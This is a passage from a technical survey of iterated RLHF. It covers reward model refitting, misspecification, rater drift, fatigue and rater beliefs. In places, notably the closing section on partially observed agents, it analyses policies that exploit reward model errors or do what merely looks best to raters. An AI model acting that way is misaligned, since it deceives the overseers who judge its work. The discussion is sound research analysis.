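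Anthropic brought the practice to language models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week, training new models on both the new comparisons and the existing data. They had found that reward models were less reliable at high scores, where data were scarce, and expected better policies to provide more data in that range.

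A controlled experiment supports this reasoning. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. Another learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly among responses from those models, responses that an early reward model had selected, and responses from the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain came from which responses the raters compared. Comparisons from the online policies were also harder to predict, with the final reward model right on 67% of held-out pairs, compared with 74% for the early models.

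Even after retraining, the reward model's predictions did not fully match crowdworkers' ratings of the online policies. Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF narrows the range of a policy's responses, which would make later comparisons less varied, so they collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

Meta did something similar for Llama 2 in 2023. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta also collected new comparisons about once a week and kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training mix throughout.

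Current practice at the large developers is less clear. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) calls industry adoption of iterated RLHF widespread, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) says that state-of-the-art pipelines have shifted toward it. Both papers are by outside researchers, and neither establishes how often developers now refresh their labels or how much of the new feedback comes from people. Open-source projects often replace human labelers entirely. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used a preference model trained on public datasets, because collecting human feedback during training is usually infeasible for groups with limited resources.

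### Labels that depend on earlier labels

Suppose two responses are equally good, so each wins half its comparisons. If the first response loses its first comparison, the policy stops producing it and its estimated win rate stays at 0%. If it wins, it gets one more comparison, and its estimate ends at 100% or 50%. The average estimate is 37.5%, below the true 50% even though the labels are unbiased, because a second comparison can correct an estimate that starts too high but the policy never collects one for an estimate that starts too low.

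The standard proof can be adapted to online collection. The proof by Zhu and colleagues depends on the average of V_i z_i, where V_i is the label minus its predicted probability and z_i is the difference between the two feature vectors. In online collection, z_i depends on earlier labels, but V_i still has mean zero given everything before comparison i, because the rater judges every pair by the same r*. In the example, the label errors sum to zero on average even though the estimated win rate is biased.

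A martingale is a running total whose next change has mean zero, given the past. Freedman's inequality and similar results show that such a total is unlikely to move far from zero, much as if its terms were independent. The estimation error therefore still shrinks on the kinds of pairs the developer keeps collecting, though the bound usually includes extra logarithmic factors. If the policy stops producing a response, the estimate of its reward can stay inaccurate, so online algorithms add an uncertainty bonus that makes the policy try such responses again.

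The online theorems also assume that the reward is fixed and realizable. As in the offline proof, V_i has mean zero only if this assumption holds. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, the same Bradley-Terry model generates the labels in every round. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) drops the Bradley-Terry formula but still draws every label from one fixed preference function and every prompt from one fixed distribution.

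### When no reward in the class is right

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed reward but not realizability. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in the class. In each of T rounds, the algorithm fits a reward to all past data by least squares. It then adds an uncertainty bonus and ζ, so the score is unlikely to be below the true reward. The round's policy maximizes this score minus the KL penalty. Such optimism makes sense here because trying an overrated response produces the data that correct its score, whereas pessimism protects a developer with a fixed dataset.

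With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret summed over all T rounds, measured by the KL-penalized objective, is at most of order

(1/τ) · [d · log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

N is the number of functions in the class, and d, which is based on the eluder dimension, measures how many times the algorithm can encounter responses whose rewards are still uncertain given its past data. In the proof, the loss in a round is at most 1/τ times the average squared error of the score, and the bonus bounds that error. Over T rounds, the uncertainty parts of the squared bonuses add up to about d · log(NT/δ), which grows only logarithmically in T if d is fixed. The ζ part adds ζ² in every round, for a total of Tζ².

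If ζ and τ are both 0.1, misspecification adds 0.1 to the loss per round, ignoring constants, for a total of 1 after ten rounds and 10 after a hundred. The policy need not get worse, since the average loss per round stays near ζ²/τ. This has the same form as the ε²/(2τ) bound for a reward model fitted once, so by this measure retraining removes the statistical error but does not reduce the misspecification error.

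The bound may be too pessimistic, because ζ is the worst error over all responses, including those the policy no longer gives. In the earlier example, the true reward was a − a²/4 and the reward model was a straight line. Over the range from 0 to 4, the best line is off by as much as 0.5. Within any interval one unit wide, some line is accurate to about 0.03, which would make ζ² 256 times smaller. Refitting the reward model to recent responses can take advantage of this smaller local error. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring error on the policy's own responses as a direction for future work.

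Their theorem has other limits as a model of RLHF. The algorithm receives noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons. The developer must also know ζ, although Hong and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and choosing among them.

### How far to move between refits

In the straight-line example, a line fitted to responses spread evenly over a unit-wide interval around c has slope 1 − c/2. If training moves the centre by η times this slope before the next refit, then

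new c = c + η(1 − c/2).

The distance from the optimum, c = 2, is therefore multiplied by 1 − η/2 each round, so the policy converges if η is between 0 and 4. (Read a as an abstract number here, since a response can't have a negative length.)

| η | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.625 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.625 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
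| 5 | 0.5 | 4.25 | −1.375 | 7.06 |

With η = 5, the true reward at the centre goes from 0.44 to −0.27 to −1.85. Each refit gets the direction of the optimum right, but the policy overshoots it by more each time. More comparisons per round would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

In RLHF, η corresponds to how far the policy trains on each reward model. If the responses are normally distributed with the same variance, 1/12, and the developer measures the KL penalty from the latest policy, exact optimization gives η = 1/(12τ). Convergence then requires τ to be above 1/48, or about 0.02. At that limit, the first round moves the policy 54 nats, which returns its true reward to its starting value. In this example, retraining converges exactly when each round improves on the one before, which a developer could check with fresh human judgements.

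Keeping old data also makes the policy move in smaller steps. With η = 5 and equal amounts of data from c = 0.5 and c = 4.25, the fitted slope is −0.19, and the policy moves from 4.25 to 3.31, instead of to −1.375 as it would without the old data. But the slope is then fitted partly to responses the policy no longer gives. When the policy reaches 1.88, close to the optimum, the slope fitted to all five rounds is still −0.18, and the next step moves the policy to 0.98.

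Wolf and colleagues tested such choices in four rounds of simulated RLHF, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the preference labels instead of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round included comparisons on 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. Training on all the comparisons so far gave much higher true reward than training on only the latest batch or on a fixed-size sample from every round. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after the fourth round with every method. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds.

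The results also depended on where the policy started each round. Restarting from the original model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization, so fresh labels don't necessarily undo what a policy learned from a bad reward model. But the stand-in rater's standard never changed, so the experiment tested retraining under more stable conditions than real raters provide.

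### Stable points that are not the best

Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may not be the best one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) sets out the general theory, which covers models whose use changes the data they are later judged on, such as a traffic forecast that alters which roads drivers take. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if θ minimizes the loss on D(θ), so refitting it to those data changes nothing. It is performatively optimal if no other parameters θ′ have a lower loss on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that there can be several stable points and that the optimal point need not be stable.

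Retraining can converge to a stable point that is the worst model in its class. For example, let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be θ²/2 − θz, and suppose that deploying θ produces data z = 0.75θ. If θ starts at 1, the data are z = 0.75 and the best fit to them is θ = 0.75. The next refit gives 0.56, and the process converges to zero, the only stable point. But a deployed model's loss on its own data is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Retraining moves toward zero because each refit treats the data as fixed and does not account for how a smaller θ would change them.

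Whether this can happen depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Let ε be the sensitivity, the most the data distribution can move per unit change in θ. Let γ be a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in θ, and β a bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data. Repeated refitting converges to a stable point if ε < γ/β. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a family of problems like the one above in which the stable point is the worst choice of θ whenever ε > γ/(2β). With γ = β = 1, a sensitivity of 0.75 meets both conditions, so refitting in these problems converges to the worst choice. *Performative Prediction* also identifies cases where stable points are nearly optimal, and shows that adding a quadratic penalty to the loss can lead retraining to such a point.

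In RLHF, θ stands for the reward model's parameters, and deploying the reward model means training a policy on it. Suppose each round restarts from the original policy, as in one of the methods Wolf and colleagues tested. In the straight-line example, raising the slope by 1 moves the policy by η, and moving the policy by 1 lowers the next fitted slope by 1/2, so retraining converges if η/2 is below 1. Given unlimited data, a quadratic reward model would recover the same r* wherever the policy was, so it would settle after one refit for any η. Realizability removes the feedback between the policy and the fitted reward. The online theorems that assume realizability can therefore treat later rounds mainly as a source of better coverage.

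Under misspecification, a stable policy can be poor. In the example so far, training could change only the centre of the responses. Suppose it could also narrow their spread, and that they start with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Their average true reward is 2 − (4 + 4)/4 = 0, while a policy that always gave a = 2 would earn 1. But the best-fitting line is flat, so training on it leaves the policy unchanged, and each refit gives the same line. The loss of 1 persists even with unlimited fresh labels, because a straight line cannot reward a policy for being less spread out.

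Performative prediction describes such stable points well, but its definition of an optimal point does not suit this setting. An optimal point in that theory minimizes only the prediction loss, whereas the developer cares about the policy's true reward. With normally distributed responses of standard deviation s, the line's mean squared error is s⁴/8 wherever the policy is centred. A policy that always gave the same terrible response would reduce that error to zero and so count as optimal.

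The conditions for convergence also fit RLHF poorly. They require a loss that curves upward everywhere in the parameters, which neural networks lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this requirement by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. That suits reward models, since two networks that give identical scores train the same policy. But the policy must still respond smoothly to changes in the scores. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and the learned reward difference between them falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the probability of the first drops from 52.5% to 47.5% when τ is 0.1, but from 99.995% to 0.005% when τ is 0.001. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimizing a misspecified reward may make the policy jump discontinuously. Wolf and colleagues, who apply performative prediction to iterated RLHF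 in an appendix, say that PPO does not generally meet the sensitivity condition.

### Training that accounts for the next refit

Gauthier and colleagues look for a way to avoid bad stable points. They treat iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Here the policy moves first and the refitted reward model is the response. Standard training raises the current score and ignores the effect of the policy's responses on the next reward model. The full gradient includes that effect, which amounts to training on a corrected reward,

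r̂(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

I(x, y), the influence of a response, is how the reward model's parameters would change if that response had slightly more weight in the data. ḡ is the average effect of a parameter change on the scores of the policy's responses.

If the reward model is linear with a constant term and the developer fits it to true rewards by unpenalized least squares, the correction equals r* − r̂, so the corrected reward is exactly the true reward. In the example with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the flat line gives every response a score of 0. The correction adds 1 at a = 2 and subtracts 3 at a = 6, which pushes the policy to narrow its responses. The remedy is hard to apply because it requires the reward model's error on each response, and a developer who knew that would not need a reward model.

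For comparisons and large networks, Gauthier and colleagues therefore use an approximation that avoids inverting a matrix of second derivatives and does not require the true reward. In their tests with Llama-3.2-1B, it gave better-aligned responses than standard iterated RLHF. They use "alignment collapse" to mean that the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining reinforces them. In small networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. Wolf and colleagues also used reward models much smaller than their stand-in rater, but overoptimization tended to shrink. Retraining a misspecified reward model can therefore lead to collapse but does not always do so. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) says more generally that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize retraining loops, which is consistent with the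 success of keeping all the comparisons.

### Adapting the reward model without new labels

All of these methods need someone to label the new responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method, DIAL, that needs labels only for the old ones. It trains a network on labelled comparisons of old responses and unlabelled responses from the current policy. One output of the network learns to predict the human choices. Another, called the critic, learns to distinguish old responses from new ones, while the network adjusts its internal features to prevent this. The hope is that if the two sets have similar features, what the reward model learned from the old responses will apply to the new ones. Importance weighting instead changes how much each old comparison counts and leaves the features alone.

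Wu and Choudhury tested this on 227 prompts from XSTest, which mixes questions a model should refuse with ones it should answer, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for 20 epochs. After each epoch, they sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to these responses. A larger model judged whether each response complied or refused. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

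They support the method with a theorem that bounds the reward model's error on new responses by its error on old ones plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. This distance is how far, on average, one must move the old responses to turn them into the new ones, and K limits how fast the learned reward can change as the response changes. The proof treats the error as a smooth function of the responses, but the error also depends on which response is better, and that can change abruptly.

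The quadratic reward gives a counterexample. Let the learned reward be a itself, so K = 1, and let the old pair of responses be 1.4 and 2.5. Their true rewards are 0.91 and 0.94, so the reward model ranks them correctly, and its error by the theorem's measure is 25%. Moving both responses up by 0.2 changes the true rewards to 0.96 and 0.88. This reverses the true ranking and raises the error to 75%, above the theorem's bound of 35%. A valid bound would need a further assumption about how the true ranking changes between old and new responses.

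Unlabelled responses show what the policy now does but not how raters would judge it. If raters have only compared answers where the longer one was better, no number of unlabelled long answers will show where length stops helping. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the related risk that the network may align the two sets through a shortcut without transferring the concept behind the choices. XSTest is a favourable case because whether a response should comply or refuse depends on the prompt and does not change with the policy.

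## Raters whose standards change over time

Fresh labels correct a reward model only if they measure the same thing as the old ones. The online theorems ensure this by assuming a fixed r*, but a rater's standard can change for reasons unrelated to training. Events can change which answer is correct. In the PRISM comparison about the South African president, "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer until February 2018. A developer may revise the labelling instructions, so that an answer that used to win for being thorough now loses for being long. Raters get tired, and people who grow used to better models may expect more. (Hiring different raters can shift the pooled labels in the same way, and preferences that the AI system itself changes are a separate problem.)

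Suppose a developer has 1,000 old comparisons of responses A and B and 250 new ones. A wins 80% of the old comparisons but only 20% of the new ones, so it wins 850 of all 1,250, or 68%. The fitted reward is therefore 0.75 higher for A than for B, although by the current standard it should be 1.39 lower. The standard proof requires the label errors V_i to average zero at the current reward weights, but for the old labels they average 0.6.

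New labels correct this slowly. B overtakes A only once the new labels outnumber the old, and A's pooled share falls to 21% only after 59,000 new labels. If each old label counts for one tenth, A's share is (80 + 50)/(100 + 250), or 37%, and B ranks first immediately. The ranking is right for any weight below one quarter.

Dropping the old labels removes the bias but leaves only 250 labels, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Here the reduction in bias outweighs the added variance, but it wouldn't if the standard had barely moved. If 22% of the old labels had favoured A, pooling all the labels would give a root-mean-square error of 2.0 points, lower than using the new labels alone. With these sample sizes, pooling is more accurate if the standard has moved by less than about 2.8 points, but the developer usually doesn't know how far it has moved.

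### Non-stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to this problem. They let the true reward depend on the time t at which the rater makes the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ at time t) = σ(r*(x, y₁, t) − r*(x, y₀, t)).

The goal is a policy that scores well under the reward at the present time, T. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss but multiplies the loss on each comparison by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the comparison and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (This γ is unrelated to the slope γ in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues.) With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 14 time steps. The method needs no extra labels, but every label must have a date.

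The table applies this to the example, with the 1,250 labels spread evenly over 100 time steps and the standard changing for the last 20. The effective number of labels is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same sampling error.

| Discount γ | Old labels' share of the weight | Fitted share for A | Effective labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 1,250 | 1.1 points |
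| 0.99 | 71% | 63% | 1,155 | 1.2 points |
| 0.95 | 35% | 41% | 482 | 1.8 points |
| 0.90 | 12% | 27% | 237 | 2.6 points |
| 0.80 | 1% | 21% | 112 | 3.8 points |

A lower γ brings the fit closer to the current share of 20% but makes it noisier. A developer who knew the date of the change could get a better fit than any row in the table by using only the last 250 labels, all at full weight.

The theorem for this method keeps most of the usual assumptions. Policies are log-linear, some weight vector θ*_t in the class gives the best policy at each time, the reference policy covers the feature space, and prompts come from one distribution. Each time step also contributes a similar number of labels. In place of stationarity, Son and colleagues assume a limit on total drift,

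Σ ‖θ*_{t+1} − θ*_t‖ ≤ B_T,

and the developer must know B_T. Their proof splits the estimation error in two. The learning error comes from randomness in the labels, as before. The tracking error comes from the difference between the choice probabilities when the rater gave each label and those under the current standard, which is the term that the stationary proof sets to zero.

With γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)), the regret is at most of order

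d · √B_T · n^(−1/4),

up to logarithmic factors, compared with n^(−1/2) under a fixed standard. Halving the bound takes 16 times the data instead of four. The slower rate has a simple explanation. A discount factor of γ gives the estimate a memory of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which here is proportional to √T. Since n grows in proportion to T, only about √n labels count, and the usual square-root law applied to √n labels gives n^(−1/4).

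As stated, though, the bound can't hold for every pattern of drift that the budget allows. If raters keep one standard through the last label and then reverse it, the data are the same as if nothing had changed. No method could detect the reversal, so the regret stays large however big n is. The appendix bounds the tracking error with an inequality that works when drift is spread evenly over time but fails when it comes at the end. With even drift the rate still holds, because the last √T steps contain only 1/√T of the total drift.

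A fixed budget also excludes standards that move at a steady speed, because B_T then grows in proportion to T. In this case the bound grows with n, and the developer can reduce the error by labelling faster but not by labelling for longer. Suppose the standard moves by v per step and the developer keeps the last H steps, with m labels each. The sampling error is then about 1/√(mH) and the drift error about vH. With the best choice of H, the total error is of order (v/m)^(1/3), so collecting labels eight times as fast halves it.

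Discounting comparisons by age also discards evidence about preferences that haven't changed. If new instructions affect only medical advice, old comparisons of computer code are as good as before. *PEARL* (2026) proposes forgetting selectively when only some preferences drift, and proves that this adds less total uncertainty than uniform forgetting when the drift is sparse. It also shows how much a policy can lose by never adapting. If 10% of users reverse their preferences and the policy loses an average of 0.5 each time it serves one of them, the loss is 0.05 per interaction until the policy changes.

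### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated the drift in all their experiments. In a synthetic test with eight-dimensional features, the true weights stayed constant for 33 time steps, rotated over the next 33 and then stayed constant again. The discounted method ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did much worse. A sliding window, which drops old labels, was about as accurate when its length matched the final stable period, but it was more sensitive to the choice of length than the discounted method was to γ.

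The other tests used Llama-2-7b-chat and measured how often the policy's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs by the latest standard.

| Source of the drift | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey answers move gradually from the US to Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% with discounting, about 55% without |
| Labels switch from one reward model (PairRM) to another (ArmoRM) | Discounting ahead by up to 20 points |
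| Labels move gradually from a helpfulness score to a safety score | Discounting ahead by more than 10 points |

In the second test, Son and colleagues varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed from 50% to 100%. Discounting helped most when nearly every preference had reversed and the switch came late. The latest switch left four old labels for each new one, as in the example above. When 70% or fewer of the preferences differed, the two methods performed about equally, and discounting did no harm when nothing changed. These experiments show that discounting works against severe drift, but real standards rarely reverse on most questions at once. For sudden switches between helpfulness and safety, the researchers also set γ with a formula that uses the date of the switch. A developer would know this date after revising the instructions, but not when expectations change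 gradually.

Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference. In principle, a reward model that takes the date as an input could represent r*(x, y, t) as one fixed function, which would restore stationarity. But training the policy requires the reward at the present date, and all the labels come from earlier dates, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### Rising expectations of AI answers

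Direct evidence of long-term drift comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models and can vote that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that the average one would be expected to score 78% against the 2023 average. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes ended near where it began, as if voters' expectations had risen as fast as the models improved.

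The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rising standards can leave this share unchanged, because lowering the reward of every response by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them. Chen's result is therefore more worrying for a developer who trains on absolute ratings than for one who trains on comparisons. Comparisons could still have drifted, since changes on particular topics could cancel out in the average. It is also hard to tell from public votes whether standards rose, questions got harder, or different people visited.

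### What repeated questions can reveal

In ordinary preference data, a change in the labels over time doesn't prove that the raters' standards have changed, because the responses also change as the policy improves. A developer can avoid this confusion by having raters label the same pairs again.

A changed answer alone is not evidence of drift either. If a rater with a fixed standard picks A 80% of the time, two independent answers differ 32% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model infers reward differences from this inconsistency. Drift appears as extra disagreement between answers given far apart in time. If the probability of picking A is p in the first period and q in the second, answers from different periods disagree more often than answers from the same period by exactly (p − q)². When p is 80% and q is 20%, the rates are 68% and 32%, a difference of 0.36, or 0.6². The answers must be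 independent given the rater's standard, so a rater who remembers her first answer from the same session would make drift look larger than it is.

This test is useful for detecting large changes in individual raters, including opposite changes that cancel out in the average. For a small shift shared by all raters, tracking the overall result on a fixed set of pairs works better. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% at two standard errors takes about 800 judgements in each period. The same shift would produce only 0.25 percentage points of excess disagreement, which would take about 320,000 repeats within periods and as many between them to detect.

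Published studies in which raters repeat their judgments are much rarer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. A rater with a constant 80% chance of preferring one response over the other would also repeat her choice 68% of the time, so these figures are consistent with no drift.

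*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) has more informative data, although not about AI responses. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, including six questions that appeared twice in every session. Among 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, answers to a repeated question differed from the person's usual answer 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more tradeoffs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fixed reward difference of 2.7 would produce the 6% rate, and a fixed difference of 1.4 would produce the 20% rate.

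Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of change with a second measure. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then measured how often the models' predictions agreed, after allowing for chance. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, which noise around a fixed standard would not explain. For people who were unstable by both measures, prediction errors were 5–16% higher than for stable people and increased over time.

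Even after confirming that raters' standards changed, the developer still has to decide which standard to use. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They might have worked out what they cared about, which would be a reason to favour their later answers. But they might instead have found a shortcut to finish sooner, which would be a reason to favour the earlier ones. Giving older answers less weight favours the later ones in either case.

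*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how to combine these checks in a small labelling project. Two annotators marked whether particular phrasings in research papers were annoying, and each saw 80 items a second time without being told. The first annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the second gave 67 the same label. The first annotator's changes into and out of "annoying" were nearly balanced, at three and four, which looks like noise. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, this looks like a shift in the annotator's standard between the two days. The repeated items alone would not have been enough to detect it, because only two of the second annotator's labels changed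 to "annoying" and none changed from it.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Describing inconsistent ratings as noise or drift assumes that the rater has a standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that she often doesn't. They distinguish non-attitudes, where a rater answers without having any preference, from constructed preferences, which she forms during the task from whatever considerations come to mind. Other inconsistencies come from measurement failures, such as careless reading, or from genuine but unsettled preferences.

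In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

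Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and judged 57% of them non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. These percentages depend heavily on judgement. The classification depends partly on whether the content gives any basis for a preference, so a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition. The sample also includes only cases where the ratings differed by 15 points or more, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

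Random answers from raters with no preference shrink the learned reward differences, just as pooling with indifferent raters does. Constructed preferences can add a bias if something in the task, such as the wording, pushes raters in the same direction. Neither effect creates a trend over time unless the tasks or the raters' habits change, so discounting old labels would reduce the effective sample size without fixing either problem.

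In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. These results show that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise, but they don't show that the filtered labels are better. On a scale that stops at 100, a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for harsh raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

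### Fatigue and other rater states

Changes within a session are easier to observe when the task has a correct answer. CIFAR-10H records the labels that 2,571 crowdworkers each gave to 200 images, in the order they gave them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies one worker who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Two others changed more gradually while passing the attention checks, so such checks can miss this kind of drift. The researchers chose these three workers because they showed drift, so the examples don't show how common it is.

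Timestamps can provide clues that raters are changing, even without correct answers to check their labels against. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Agreement among the three annotators fell most steeply in the later batches. This looks like fatigue, although runs also lengthen when one label becomes more common.

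If tired raters choose at random, the learned reward differences between responses shrink but their ranking stays the same. A shared shift in what raters prefer is more serious. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such shifts. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, the reward depends on the prompt, the response and the rater's state s, such as mood or attention. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in an altered state that raises the probability of choosing one response by δ, the probability across all labels rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 points, that rise is 3 points, which moves an even choice to 53% and adds 0.12 to the learned reward difference. After training with τ = 0.1, the odds of that response are 3.3 times what they would be without the shift.

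Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Raters who share working conditions may also shift together, so their agreement is not evidence that their labels are sound. Correlated errors also reduce the information a large workforce provides. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

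These numbers are hypothetical, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to have measured such a shift in RLHF raters. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer emotionally validating answers. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see a lot of disturbing material, and it is less clear that people who rank chatbot answers work under similar conditions.

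A developer could use timestamps and rater identities to check whether raters' choices change during a session, after a break or after a run of distressing prompts. The developer could also check whether many raters changed at once when the instructions were updated, as they should if the instructions were the cause. If the labels show no trend after accounting for changes in prompt topics and model versions, the hypothesis that raters' standards change loses support. Outsiders can do little of this, because public datasets rarely record what raters saw earlier or how long they had been working.

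The remedy depends on why the raters' standards changed. After an instruction update, a developer can relabel the affected pairs or give less weight to labels collected before it. With fatigue, the last labels in a session are the least reliable, so giving later labels more weight would make the problem worse.

### Labels that depend on beliefs about the agent

A rater's choices can also change while her values stay the same, because she has changed her mind about what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a poor one. A rater who compares clips of the two must therefore judge how well the car will drive after training, which the clips don't show.

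They tested this with videos of simulated driving. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it crash into obstacles, and a control group watched neither. All three then compared the same kinds of clips, choosing between a faster drive and a more cautious one. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study shows that beliefs can affect labels, but it provides little basis for estimating how much they do so in language-model training.

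Dandekar and colleagues also bound the loss caused by a rater's wrong belief. If the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − g), where g is the factor by which the task discounts each later step's reward. With g = 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the error. The result assumes noiseless preferences over single steps and a policy that can follow them all. In simulations on a small grid with cliffs, accurate beliefs did not always give the best results. When half the agent's moves were subject to random error, preferences based on the correct error rate gave an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for preferences based on perfect control. At an error rate of 10%, however, preferences based on perfect control did better, with 3.11 compared with 1.47.

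In iterated RLHF, raters see the policy improve, so their beliefs about it may change from round to round. Dandekar and colleagues suggest regularly showing raters how the latest policy behaves. This could make new labels more accurate but less comparable with old ones. A rater might prefer the cautious route in the first round and the fast one in the tenth, even though her values haven't changed. The developer could measure this effect by repeating a few early comparisons in later rounds and recording which version of the policy each rater had seen.

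## Raters who see only part of what the system did

Raters can also be wrong about what an agent has already done. An agent that reads web pages, edits files or runs commands does most of its work out of the rater's sight, so she judges it by a log or a final answer. The standard guarantee assumes that she sees everything that affects the reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, remove that assumption but keep the others, namely that a single rater values trajectories by a fixed true return G and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

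### What standard RLHF learns

The policy sees the full state at every step. The rater sees only an observation O(s) of the trajectory s, and several trajectories can produce the same observation. She gives each trajectory s′ that might lie behind it a probability B(s′|O(s)), which may be right or wrong, and judges by the return she expects. To her, the trajectory is therefore worth

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′|O(s)) · G(s′),

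and she prefers s₁ to s₂ with probability σ(G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)).

The usual loss treats the rater's choices as if they reflected the true return G. Fitting it to unlimited comparisons recovers G_obs, up to a constant. Training then maximizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under the policy π, instead of J(π), the average of G, which the developer wanted to maximize. RLHF therefore selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues point out that DPO has the same problem.

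In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, the label errors no longer average to zero at the true reward, and more comparisons do not help. Pooled disagreement at least leaves traces in the data, such as log-odds that do not sum to zero around a loop. Here the choices fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with G_obs as the reward. A reward model that can represent G_obs would pass every test on held-out comparisons, so the developer needs some other source of information to discover the problem. (If the same trajectory can produce different observations at random, the choice probabilities are averages over those observations, and they may fit no scalar reward.)

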